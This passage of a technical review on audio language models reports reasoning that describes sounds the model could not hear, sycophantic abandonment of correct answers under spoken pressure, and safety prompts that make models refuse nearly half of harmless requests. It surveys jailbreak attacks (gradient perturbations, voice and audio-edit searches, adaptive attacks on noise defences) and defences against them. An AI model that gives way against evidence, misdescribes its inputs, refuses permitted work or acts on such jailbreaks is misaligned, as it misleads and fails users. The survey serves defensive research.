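Further training on pairs of good and bad answers, meant to make Qwen2.5-Omni favour the good ones, helped less when the premise was also spoken. For sounds that fit the scene, training cut the success rate of assuming questions from 79.2% to 40.2% without the spoken remark, but only from 96.7% to 86.6% with it. Telling the model to think step by step made it do slightly worse with or without the remark.

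### Fewer false claims or fewer answers?

A model can avoid false claims by declining to answer, so a low hallucination rate may be a poor measure of what it knows. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) examines this with 12,000 open-ended questions about 3,000 recordings of music, everyday sounds and speech. Half of the questions contain a false claim about the recording, such as asking how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell. The other half are about related facts. Some of these ask for something the model could not know, such as which microphone somebody used to record breaking glass, and others contain a factual error, such as Alberta being a US state.

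A response counts as hallucinated if any claim in it lacks support. A response that corrects the premise or admits uncertainty counts as grounded. This matters for measuring honesty because the scoring rules of two earlier benchmarks often counted such responses as hallucinated. Soi and colleagues had people check 1,000 responses from each benchmark, and the reviewers found far fewer hallucinations than the original scoring showed.

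None of the ten models was reliable. Qwen2.5-Omni had the lowest overall hallucination rate, at 36.1% of responses, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash at 36.5%, while MiMo-Audio's rate was 74.8%. The questions were designed to elicit false answers, so ordinary users should see lower rates. The judge also relied on written descriptions of the recordings, which can omit sounds that are present.

Qwen2.5-Omni's good result owes a lot to silence. On factual questions related to everyday sounds and speech, it hallucinated in only 15.2% and 18.1% of responses, but it declined to answer about three-quarters of them. If none of those refusals contained a false claim, the rates among the questions it did answer were roughly

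15.2 / 25 ≈ 61% for sounds

18.1 / 25 ≈ 72% for speech

Declining is the honest response to a question about an unknown microphone, but it is merely unhelpful when the model could have answered. The overall rate does not distinguish these two cases, so an attack could lower a model's hallucination rate just by making it decline more often.

Without any attack on the audio, all ten models hallucinated least on speech and most on music. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rates were 27.7% on speech and 47.6% on music. Soi and colleagues suggest that this is because words give a model explicit evidence to check a question against, while a melody needs more interpretation.

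They also tested how far false claims come from the model's expectations about language. At each step, a method called audio-aware decoding computes the scores of possible next tokens twice, with and without the recording, and combines them:

adjusted score = γ × score with audio − δ × score without audio

The positive weights γ and δ set the strength of the correction, which lowers the scores of words that the model would have written without the audio. This cut Kimi-Audio's hallucination rate from 50.5% to 32.8% and MiMo-Audio's from 74.8% to 56.0%, so both models had evidently been basing answers on what was likely rather than on the audio. Qwen2.5-Omni's overall rate barely changed, though it made fewer false claims about the contents of speech and more about everyday sounds.

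### A wrong answer spoken over the recording

Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, mixed recordings with a synthetic voice that repeated a wrong answer several times, no louder than the original sound. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni and a version of Audio Flamingo 3 that writes out its reasoning. On questions about animal sounds, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell from about 75% to about 25%. Qwen2.5-Omni was slightly less affected.

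The team also tested whether the written reasoning influences the final answer. They cut it short, inserted mistakes or replaced parts of it with meaningless text, and the more they changed, the more often the answer changed. Rewording it without altering the meaning had almost no effect. The reasoning therefore helped determine the answer and was not just a justification produced afterwards. But reasoning can determine the answer even if it has little to do with the recording.

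To test that link, Mousavi and colleagues replaced the whole recording with silence and had a language model rate how closely the new reasoning matched the original, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (identical in meaning). On one general test, Audio Flamingo still scored 3.65, compared with 4.44 when they added only faint noise. It often described sounds as if it could hear them. Qwen2.5-Omni frequently stated that it could hear nothing, which is the honest response, and on animal sounds its score dropped to 2.35. The score is an indirect measure, since a model can keep its reasoning similar by repeating the question. It also doesn't show whether a model misled by the voice admitted to relying on it, and we would need to know that to call its explanation dishonest.

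The model may also take a voice that announces the answer as a hint from the user. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, found much stronger effects when the voice named an answer option than when it named an object. They gave models the same false answer as typed text, as speech added to a video's soundtrack, or as writing on the screen. The table shows how often each model chose the false answer on a multiple-choice test about videos.

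| Model | No false answer supplied | Typed | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 17.7% | 76.9% | 60.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.6% | 36.6% | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5% | 53.8% | 43.4% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 46.6% | 32.2% | 41.0% |

Speech misled all four models, but typed text misled three of them more. The false answer worked because the models understood it. PandaGPT, which has trouble understanding speech, was hardly affected.

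Experiments of this kind test speech as a way of conveying false information, and show very little about continuous input. The attacker needs no gradients and uses plain words, which would survive if the sound were rounded to discrete tokens or transcribed. Even the quietest version used recorded speech. Most people failed to notice the voice, but Qwen2.5-Omni chose the false answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 18.3% without it. A computed perturbation might produce similar errors, but these experiments didn't measure how often.

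### Giving way to a spoken objection

Users can also push a model into a false statement by disagreeing with it. Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with users against the evidence. *Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the share of correct answers that a model changes under misleading pressure. The researchers rejected the model's answer, asked "Are you sure?", suggested a different answer, or put a wrong answer in the instructions.

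Their comparison of text and speech uses arithmetic problems and moral questions, with a synthetic voice for the spoken versions:

| Model | All text | Only the pressure spoken | Only the question spoken | Both spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.8% | 42.4% | 45.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini family | 3.8% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 23.9% |
| Average | 14.1% | 18.4% | 18.5% | 41.5% |

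Speaking either part alone added a little over 4 points. If the two effects added up, speaking both would give an average of about 23%, but the average was nearly twice that. Yao and colleagues suggest that the models retain a spoken question less firmly and treat a spoken objection as a stronger signal.

This is closer to dishonesty than mishearing is, since the models had already given the right answer and received no new evidence against it. However, the score also counts changes of answer caused by confusion. When the user suggested a particular wrong answer, most changes were to that answer, so confusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Speech also did not make the models more open to correction in general. When the first answer was wrong and the user's objection was valid, the models corrected themselves 30.6% of the time in text and 22.7% when everything was spoken.

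The result seems to conflict with that of Chen and Ghadiyaram, who mostly found text more persuasive. But they added a false answer to a video and never had the question spoken, whereas the large effect here came from combining a spoken question with a spoken objection. If speech itself is responsible, transcribing both before they reach the model should remove most of the effect, but the comparison did not include a system that does this. Ordinary noise is a less likely cause, because adding café or forest sounds had no consistent effect on sycophancy, at least at levels where the models could still answer the questions.

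## How well do noise, filters and safety prompts protect a speech model?

Noise, filters and safety prompts all stop a large share of attacks not designed to get around them. They are much less effective against an attacker who adapts to them or keeps trying, and the most protective prompts also make models refuse many harmless requests. Their advantage is that developers can add them to a finished model without retraining it.

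### Adding noise to the recording

Peri and colleagues defended their SpeechGuard models by adding random noise to every recording before the model received it. They reasoned that random noise drowns out a computed perturbation but that a speech encoder copes well with it. The table shows the attack success rate with the noise at different levels below the speech.

| Backbone | No defence | 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
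|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Flan-T5-XL, speech model first trained to transcribe | 90.9% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B, speech model first trained to transcribe | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Mistral-7B with written safety training, speech model first trained to transcribe | 93.9% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Even the faintest noise stopped most attacks, although it had only about 1.6 to 6 times the energy of the perturbations. Some of the remaining successes may have little to do with the attack, since noise at this level also made the models comply with up to 5% of unaltered recordings within three tries.

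The noise doesn't remove the perturbation, so "drowning out" is a slightly misleading description. In the earlier linear example, an aligned change raised the score by 0.32, while random noise of the same energy typically shifted it by 0.0018. Adding both would still raise the score by about 0.32, so noise wouldn't protect that model. The success of noise on real models suggests that a perturbation works only when many samples have nearly the values the attacker chose. This fits what Chen and colleagues found when they deleted frequency bands, which is that perturbations are fragile. SpeechGuard's attack also stopped at the first harmful answer, so its perturbations were probably only just strong enough to work.

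The defence makes the model less helpful to ordinary users. In the helpfulness tests described earlier, noise at 60 and 30 dB lowered scores by 7 to 12 percentage points. The team did not measure helpfulness at 24 dB, the level it used to test an adaptive attack.

For that test, Peri and colleagues attacked the Flan-T5-XL model that had first learned to transcribe, with the 24 dB noise on. The attack succeeded on 68.2% of recordings when the attacker knew about the noise, compared with 2.5% when the attacker did not and 90.9% when there was no defence. But the average signal-to-perturbation ratio fell from 60 dB to 10 dB, so the perturbations had 100,000 times as much energy relative to the speech. At 10 dB, a perturbation has about a third of the speech's amplitude, and a listener would hear it clearly.

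This loudness is a problem for an attacker who hides a perturbation in a recording for other people to play, but not for one who uploads a file to get a harmful answer for themselves.

A determined attacker could probably raise the success rate above 68%. Peri and colleagues allowed only 100 updates and warn that more could raise it. An attacker could also average the gradient over many random draws of noise at each update, which favours changes that work whatever the noise is. Chen, Song and colleagues used the same idea to keep adversarial sounds working despite the echoes of different rooms. The SpeechGuard appendix mentions larger steps but not this averaging.

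### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of the same input and returns the most common result. Peri and colleagues describe their defence as a simplified version that uses a single noisy copy.

Taking a majority vote over several noisy copies of the input helps only if the noise defeats the attack on most copies. Suppose a perturbation survives the noise 30% of the time, independently for each copy. With nine copies, it succeeds on a majority only 9.9% of the time. If it survives 70% of the time, it succeeds on a majority 90.1% of the time, so voting is worse than using a single noisy copy.

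Open-ended answers rarely match word for word, so they must be grouped by meaning before votes can be counted. *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generates ten answers, nine from noisy copies of the input and one from the original. It converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, sorts the vectors into two groups, and returns the answer closest to the centre of the larger group.

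*SmoothGuard* is meant for both images and audio, but its tests used only images. On LLaVA-1.5, the average success rate of adversarial images fell from 41.4% to 23.5%. On Qwen2.5-VL, where attacks rarely succeeded even without the defence, it fell from 3.5% to 1.8%. In a smaller test, moderate noise cut the success rate from 58.8% to 30.9%, and three times as much noise cut it only to 25.8%. Accuracy on ordinary questions began to decline at noise levels above that.

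This protection is much weaker than what SpeechGuard got from a single noisy copy, but the two are hard to compare. Su and colleagues used one image for all requests, and a perturbation that works with many requests may be less affected by noise than one made for a single recording. They did not test an attacker who knew about the noise and the vote. The defence also needs ten answers for every request, which would be a lot of computation for a voice assistant that has to reply quickly.

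### What a certificate guarantees

Tests show only that particular attacks failed. A certificate of robustness is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result, whatever method the attacker uses. Randomised smoothing can provide one. Suppose the model gives result A on a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The vote then stays at A for every perturbation δ whose length ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared changes, is below

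R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 0.5 gives 0, 0.84 gives about 1 and 0.999 gives about 3.1. The formula works because a small perturbation only slightly changes which noisy copies are likely. Researchers can't test every noisy copy, so they estimate p from a sample, and the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

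Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, certified a small network that recognises spoken keywords. With 10,000 noisy copies per recording, the vote was both correct and certified for about 92% of the one-second clips. At the highest noise level, the median certificate covered perturbations at least 66 dB below the speech. A stronger certificate at that noise level would need more than 10,000 copies, because even a unanimous vote leaves a little uncertainty about p.

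The noise in this test was about 34 dB below the speech, which gave it more than 1,500 times the energy of the largest perturbation that the certificate covered. The gap grows with the length of the recording. For a recording of n samples and a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies, it follows from the formula that

certified ratio = noise ratio + 20 × log₁₀ ( √n / 3.2 )

with both ratios in decibels below the speech. The eight-second voice message has 128,000 samples, so the last term is about 41 dB. Noise at 24 dB, the loudest that SpeechGuard used, could therefore certify the message only against perturbations at least 65 dB below the speech. That would cover SpeechGuard's quietest perturbations, at 68 dB, but not those at 62 or 64 dB, and certainly not the adaptive ones at 10 dB.

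A speech language model can write anything, so its answers can't be put directly to a vote like a keyword recogniser's short list of possible results. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, therefore use a judge to label each answer harmful or harmless. The vote is then between two labels, and the certificate guarantees only that the majority label stays the same, not that the answer is correct or useful. The proof also assumes that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers equally often, but real judges may not. Chen and colleagues' judge, for example, missed jailbreaks somewhat more often than it raised false alarms.

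Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6 with harmful written requests and noisy images. The certified radius with 100 noisy copies was on average about half that with 10,000. On four data-centre graphics processors, certifying took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. For one request, the model gave mostly harmful answers, so no radius could be certified.

No published work appears to certify the open-ended answers of a speech language model. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) applies smoothing to transcription. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) limits how far a perturbation can turn an encoder's output vectors, but the answer could still change within that limit. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes certifying the whole process, including how a model follows instructions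 and writes its answer, as still challenging. Even a complete certificate of this kind would cover only small changes added to the sound, so an attacker could still reword the request, use another voice or append a loud sound.

### A protective sound pattern

*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses projected gradient descent, the attacker's own method, to find a perturbation that makes the model refuse. The defended system adds this perturbation to the spectrogram of every input. The spectrogram is the table of sound strengths in different frequency bands that the encoder works from, and it was chosen because changing the waveform reduced the model's usefulness more.

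The challenge is to make the model refuse jailbreaks without damaging its understanding of speech. Jin and colleagues first tried to penalise patterns that caused transcription errors, but this did little to preserve usefulness. They then restricted the pattern to certain frequency bands. For each band f, they calculated

s = g_refuse / ( g_transcribe + ε )

Here g_refuse is the average size of the gradient of the refusal loss in that band, g_transcribe is the same average for the transcription loss, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means that changing the band strongly affects refusal but hardly affects transcription. The pattern uses only the bands with the highest scores.

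Across four models, ALMGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks designed for audio to 4.6%. On Qwen2-Audio with ALMGuard, AdvWave succeeded 3.1% of the time and the attack by Gupta and colleagues succeeded 0.5% of the time. Jin and colleagues also report that ALMGuard worked well against attacks not used to compute its pattern, strongly resisted adaptive attacks, and did not noticeably reduce performance on two benchmarks of harmless tasks.

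They support the claim about unseen attacks with a theorem, but it offers little assurance. With probability at least 1 − α, the average refusal loss on future jailbreaks exceeds the average on n training examples by no more than

√( ln(2/α) / 2n )

on a scale from 0 to 1. For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, that is about 0.043. However, the theorem assumes that future jailbreaks come from the same distribution as the training examples, whereas an attacker is free to invent something different. It also holds for a pattern chosen without looking at the examples, and ALMGuard computes its pattern from them. The case for ALMGuard therefore rests on the experiments.

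Attackers can also adapt to a fixed pattern more easily than to random noise. An attacker who knows the pattern can include it in the gradient calculation and search for a perturbation that still works. The pattern may also cause over-refusal, because the optimisation rewards refusing jailbreaks but never rewards answering harmless requests. Only the choice of frequency bands protects ordinary use, and it does so indirectly.

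### Output filters and safety prompts

A filter on the model's answers does not need to analyse the sound, because a jailbreak, whatever the method, has to produce a harmful answer in the output, where the filter can check it. A safety prompt is even simpler, since the developer just adds a written instruction for the model to reject malicious requests.

Peng and colleagues tested two output filters and three safety prompts on the twelve models in *JALMBench*, using plain harmful speech and eight kinds of jailbreak. The table separates the three attacks that keep trying until something works: PAP (here, up to 40 persuasive rewordings), BoN and the black-box version of AdvWave. The last two columns are averages calculated from the paper's results.

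| Defence | Type | All nine tests | Plain speech and five other attacks | Three attacks with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.7% | 29.4% | 93.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Output filter | 34.5% | 9.9% | 83.8% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Output filter | 44.1% | 21.7% | 88.9% |
| JailbreakBench | Safety prompt | 45.3% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| FigStep | Safety prompt | 41.9% | 22.2% | 81.2% |
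| AdaShield | Safety prompt | 31.0% | 14.4% | 64.2% |

Attacks had the lowest overall success rate against AdaShield, but Llama Guard 3 did better on the tests without repeated tries. On plain speech input, compliance fell from 16.3% to 0.2% with Llama Guard 3 and to 4.5% with AdaShield. Llama Guard 3 lowered accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by only 0.1 percentage points, while AdaShield lowered it by up to 6.3 points. Peng and colleagues suggest that models gave AdaShield's safety prompt priority over the user's instructions.

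Neither defence works well against an attacker who keeps trying. A filter that catches most harmful answers still fails if the attacker can keep producing new ones until it misses one. Llama Guard 3 raised the average number of tries before BoN succeeded from 37 to 117. But AdvWave needed only 7.8 rounds instead of 4.0, which is hardly an obstacle unless the service limits repeated requests.

None of these tests used a perturbation computed from gradients, so they don't show how well the defences would handle one. An output filter should catch many of the harmful answers such a perturbation produces, because the perturbation doesn't change what makes an answer harmful. However, an attacker who knew about the filter could aim for harmful answers that it would miss. A filter for harmful content would also miss most of the attacks on helpfulness and honesty described earlier, such as those that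 produce an empty answer or a false transcript.

### The cost in refused requests

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a poor measure of over-refusal, because few of those questions look dangerous. Feng and colleagues measured refusals directly with 100 harmless spoken requests. They tested a defensive prompt and VoiceShield, a guard that is built on the speech recogniser Whisper and classifies the recording before the model answers. The table gives averages over ten open models.

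| Test | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |
| Harmful requests, plain speech | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreak instructions spoken aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request placed inside a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request hidden among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 voices and speaking styles | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
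| Best of 20 audio edits | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average over the six harmful tests | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |

VoiceShield blocked almost all openly stated jailbreaks, so it evidently detects some harmful wording reliably. But it barely affected the search over different voices. An attacker who can try 20 voices and speaking styles still gets past both VoiceShield and the model for 44% of requests. The safety prompt, which works inside the model, helped against every attack, but it also made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests.

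The study's other figures show how broad this caution was. Feng and colleagues counted how many of the 200 plain requests, half of them harmless, all ten models answered. The count was 23 without a defence, 14 with VoiceShield and only two with the prompt.

Whether the safety prompt is worth using depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives 10,000 plain spoken requests and 1% of them are harmful. At the measured rates, the prompt would prevent about 7 harmful answers and cause about 2,870 extra refusals, or more than 400 refusals for each harmful answer prevented. Most everyday requests are probably less borderline than those in a safety benchmark, so the real number of refusals should be lower. The prompt is also easier to justify if attackers use jailbreaks or if a single harmful answer could do great damage.

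*SARSteer* also reports that prompt-based defences cause models to refuse harmless speech. Liao and colleagues instead strengthen refusal only when the model's internal activations indicate a risk. Feng and colleagues did not test closed products, white-box attacks or adaptive attacks, so even the prompt's 6.4% may be optimistic for an attacker with access to gradients.

### Transcribing the speech first

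A developer could also return to the cascade, where a perturbation can affect the answer only by changing the transcript. The text model's safety training then applies in full, and an ordinary text filter can check the request.

None of the comparisons above includes transcription as a defence, but other results suggest it would help. LLaMA-Omni refused nearly all harmful requests in writing but not in speech, so an accurate transcript should restore most of its refusals. In *SPIRIT*, Whisper still got most of the words right in the attacked recordings, so much of the harmful request would reach the text model in a form it had learned to refuse.

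Transcription could make other attacks more effective. In *JALMBench*, text jailbreaks worked less well when spoken, probably in part because models failed to follow long recordings. One template made SpeechGPT comply with 82% of written requests but only 10% of spoken ones. A good speech recogniser would remove this protection by turning the recording back into text.

The recogniser can also be attacked. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech produce every wrong transcript they targeted. The main danger, as with the encoder attack by Ziv and colleagues, is that an attacker replaces a user's words with a harmless-looking command, because such a command gives neither the text model nor a filter grounds to reject it.

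A transcript loses the speaker's tone and identity, as well as background sounds that may put an alarming sentence in a harmless context. Luo and colleagues warn that even discrete speech tokens risk losing acoustic cues relevant to safety, and a plain transcript keeps far less of the sound than most tokens do.

A compromise is to give the sound to the speech model and use the transcript only for a safety check. The model still receives the speaker's tone of voice, and a perturbation that leaves the words intact would no longer hide a harmful request from the check. An attacker would have to make the recogniser transcribe something innocent while the speech model still received the harmful request. This is harder if the two use different encoders, since perturbations often fail to transfer between models. The check would not stop a harmful request whose wording already gets past a text filter.

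## Can retraining or changing a model's internal activations protect it?

Retraining a model and changing its internal activations have both sharply reduced harmful answers, in some tests to below 1%. But most of these tests used attacks computed without the defence in place, or no computed perturbations. Researchers attacked the retrained models directly only in tests of adversarial training, and even the best of those models gave harmful answers to 29% of the attacked questions.

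### Training on attacked speech

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse unaltered requests. Adversarial training uses requests that an attack has already altered. Mądry and colleagues describe it as two nested optimisations:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is again the model's weights and L the loss, but y is now the correct response, such as a refusal. The inner maximization finds the perturbation that does the most damage at the current weights, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to make this worst-case damage as small as possible. In practice, training approximates both by running a short attack on each recording, updating the weights, and attacking again because the weights have changed.

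The repeated attacks make this expensive. With 50 attack updates per recording, one pass through 6,600 harmful recordings needs

6,600 × 50 = 330,000

gradient calculations for the attacks alone, compared with 6,600 for ordinary training.

Alexos, Peri and colleagues used this amount of data and, for their larger model, this number of updates in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, presented at Interspeech in 2025. The team includes several people who worked on SpeechGuard. To limit the resources needed, they used only four hours of harmful speech and trained a small set of added weights. They also alternated adversarial training with ordinary training on harmless questions to keep the models helpful.

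Their attack alters a recording so that the model is more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, as usual, and the weight update then makes the model more likely to refuse the same altered recording. They tried this on two models, built on Flan-T5-large (800 million parameters) and Flan-T5-XL (3 billion). For comparison, they gave other copies of the models ordinary safety training on the same harmful questions without perturbations.

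The test used 66 new harmful questions in synthetic speech. The team computed new perturbations for each finished model, with 50 updates per recording. They report that such perturbations are more than 50 dB quieter than the speech.

| Backbone | Safety training | Harmless speech used | Safe responses under attack | Relevant responses under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | None | 150 hours | 4.5% | 53% |
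| Flan-T5-large | Ordinary | 150 hours | 7.6% | 69% |
| Flan-T5-large | Adversarial | 25 hours | 25.8% | 75% |
| Flan-T5-large | Adversarial | 50 hours | 33.3% | 79% |
| Flan-T5-large | Adversarial | 150 hours | 19.7% | 81% |
| Flan-T5-XL | None | 150 hours | 12.1% | 78% |
| Flan-T5-XL | Ordinary | 150 hours | 48.5% | 83% |
| Flan-T5-XL | Adversarial | 25 hours | 18.2% | 77% |
| Flan-T5-XL | Adversarial | 50 hours | 60.6% | 84% |
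| Flan-T5-XL | Adversarial | 150 hours | 71.2% | 86% |

Alexos and colleagues report a relative improvement of 45% to 300% over ordinary safety training. The larger model had the smaller relative gain, with safe responses rising from 48.5% to 71.2%. The smaller model went from about 5 safe responses out of 66 to 22, but still failed on two-thirds of the questions.

The amount of harmless speech mattered a great deal. With only 25 hours of it, adversarial training left the larger model much less safe than ordinary safety training did. The team compared these amounts on the same 66 questions, so the best result for each model is probably somewhat overstated.

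The judge also missed many harmful responses, catching only 65% of those that human annotators considered unsafe. If it missed the same share for every model and raised no false alarms, the true rate of unsafe responses for the best model would be

28.8 / 0.65 ≈ 44%

and the rate after ordinary safety training would be 51.5 / 0.65 ≈ 79%. Both models would be less safe than reported, but the advantage of adversarial training would be larger.

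The effect on helpfulness is unknown because the relevance scores cover only harmful questions under attack, and the team did not measure how often the models refused harmless questions or answered them usefully. Without an attack, the best model responded safely to all of the harmful questions, compared with 97% after ordinary safety training, but a model that refuses too readily could achieve the same result.

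This is a much harder test than replaying old perturbations, because the attacker had full access to the retrained models. Running the attack for up to 100 updates did little to increase its success against most models. However, the attack was of the same kind as in training, and the test of the tokenizer ROSETok has the same limitation. A louder attack, or one that aimed for a different response, might have succeeded more often.

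### Repairing activations

*SPIRIT* leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters its activations, the outputs of individual neurons, while it processes a recording. Djanibekov and colleagues suspected that perturbations work through a limited number of neurons that are especially sensitive to noise. To find them, they run the model on a clean recording x and the attacked version x + δ, then measure how much each neuron's activation A differs on average over the N positions in the sequence:

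ΔA = (1/N) × Σ | A(xₙ + δₙ) − A(xₙ) |

They rank the neurons by this difference, select 0.1% to 20% of them, and change the selected neurons' activations in one of three ways. Activation patching replaces each activation with its value for the clean recording, pruning sets it to zero, and bias addition adds 1 to it.

The table gives results for Qwen2-Audio. The chat score runs from 1 to 10, and the word error rate is for clean audiobook recordings.

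| Defence | Attacks stopped | Chat score | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.6% |
| Noise removal alone | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.4% |
| Random noise, lowest level tested | 97.6% | 5.96 | 7.3% |
| Patching 10% of neurons in the speech encoder | 99.9% | 6.41 | 2.9% |
| Patching 5% of neurons in the backbone | 96.3% | 6.80 | 3.2% |
| Patching 20% of neurons in the backbone | 99.1% | 6.83 | 3.7% |
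| Pruning 20% of neurons in the backbone | 90.4% | 5.64 | – |
| Adding 1 to 0.1% of neurons in the speech encoder | 100.0% | 5.97 | 85.9% |

Patching the backbone stopped 99% of attacks in one test and barely reduced performance in others, but these tests used different versions of the defence. To measure how many attacks it stopped, the team took the replacement activations from the true clean recording. A real defender doesn't have that recording, and could simply give it to the model if they did. To measure chat scores and word error rates, the team used a noise-removal program to approximate the clean recording.

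The practical version might also stop most attacks, since noise removal did so by itself, but Djanibekov and colleagues don't report how many it stops. Its advantage over noise removal alone would be helpfulness, with a chat score of about 6.8 instead of 6.28. But it needs three times as much inference, plus the noise removal.

In the last row of the table, adding 1 to a few of the encoder's neurons stopped every attack but also made the model get 86% of words wrong. The team again used phrase matching, which is a weak measure because it counts a broken answer as a successful defence.

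Choosing the most sensitive neurons worked better than choosing neurons at random, which supports the idea that some neurons matter more than others. It is less clear that a jailbreak depends on one place in the model. In their audit of AdvWave-P, Chen and colleagues patched single layers of Qwen2-Audio but could not identify one that caused the jailbreak. They found that removing part of the perturbation was more likely to stop the attack when the removal caused a larger change in the model's representation of the audio. This association was stronger in a late layer than at the backbone's input, but it doesn't prove that the late layers are responsible.

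### Moving harmful requests towards refusal

Retraining can also target a model's internal representations directly. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, do this with a method called RRS. They use the fact that refusals by the Qwen models usually begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry". A model chooses its first word from the last layer's vector v, and its score for "I" is

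score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_P v_P

where the weights w are fixed. To find changes that raise this score, the team recorded the vectors for 700 harmful spoken questions accompanied by a written instruction to refuse. They subtracted the vectors for 700 harmless questions that differed from the harmful ones by only a few words, and averaged the differences.

They then kept only the parts of the average change that raised the score for "I" the most. For example, if two weights are 2 and −1 and the corresponding changes are 0.3 and 0.4, the first change raises the score by 0.6 and the second lowers it by 0.4, so they would keep only the first. The changes they kept form a vector s.

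During fine-tuning, the model learns to shift its vector for a harmful question by +s and its vector for a harmless one by −s:

loss = Σ ‖ v_new − (v_old ± s) ‖² + ‖ θ − θ_old ‖²

The second term discourages large changes to the weights. Qwen2-Audio refused 2.1% of harmless questions with this term and 9.1% without it. Training takes about 35 minutes on two data-centre graphics processors.

The table compares RRS with two simpler kinds of training on Qwen2-Audio. The first three result columns show how often the model gave harmful responses to harmful questions.

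| Training | Spoken question, typed instruction | Typed question | Spoken question alone | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 10.9% | 6.2% | 1.3% |
| Complete example answers | 19.7% | 36.1% | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| First word of the answer only | 2.6% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 10.1% |
| RRS | 5.9% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

Training on complete answers, including refusals, made the model less safe on both typed and speech-only questions. Training on only the first word made it slightly safer than RRS did, but the model also refused about five times as many harmless questions. On the older Qwen-Audio, another training method cut harmful responses to 0.3% but made the model refuse 85% of harmless questions. RRS reduced harmful responses on Qwen-Audio from 56.7% to 7.5% and raised refusals of harmless questions from 1.1% to 2.5%, though the model's chat score fell from 6.03 to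 5.43.

Yang and colleagues designed RRS for harmful questions asked directly, and they warn that jailbreaks and adversarial attacks may still work. Their results show that retraining can restore refusals for ordinary speech, but not whether the model still refuses when a computed perturbation is added to the audio.

### Adding a refusal direction

*SARSteer* steers the model towards refusal by adding a vector to its activations, without changing its weights. To find this vector, the method records the model's activations on 100 harmful spoken questions, with and without the typed words "I cannot assist with that." added. The average difference in each layer gives a vector that points towards refusal.

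Adding v to every request would also make the model refuse harmless ones. The method therefore finds the ten directions in which the activations for 100 harmless spoken questions vary most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, it removes the part of v that lies along them:

v⊥ = v − U Uᵀ v

It then adds 0.1 × v⊥ to the activations while the model answers.

The refusal direction comes from typed words because directions computed from speech made the model less safe. Adding a vector pointing from harmful to harmless spoken questions raised Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers from 51.6% to 84.0%. *SARSteer* attributes this to a large separation between harmful and harmless speech inside the model. But the vector may have made harmful requests look harmless to the model, which would also lead to more harmful answers. This doesn't explain why a second vector, pointing from answered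 to refused harmful requests, raised the rate to 90.8%.

With the direction taken from typed words, harmful answers fell to 10.8%. The method helped some newer models much less. On the same questions, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.0% to 31.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 34.0% to 30.0% for Voxtral-Mini. With the defence in place, both models refused only 0.8% of harmless questions.

### A risk score that switches on the defence

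AEGIS, the defence by Liao and colleagues, intervenes only when a request looks dangerous. It builds on their finding that signs of harm can be detectable in a model's middle layers without leading to a refusal. A small network f reads the activations h_m at the end of the input in one middle layer and computes a risk score:

g = σ( f(h_m) )

The function σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. If it exceeds a threshold, AEGIS switches on small added networks, called adapters, in a set of later layers. Each adapter updates the activations h in its layer ℓ:

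h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + α × g × B_ℓ( A_ℓ( h_ℓ ) )

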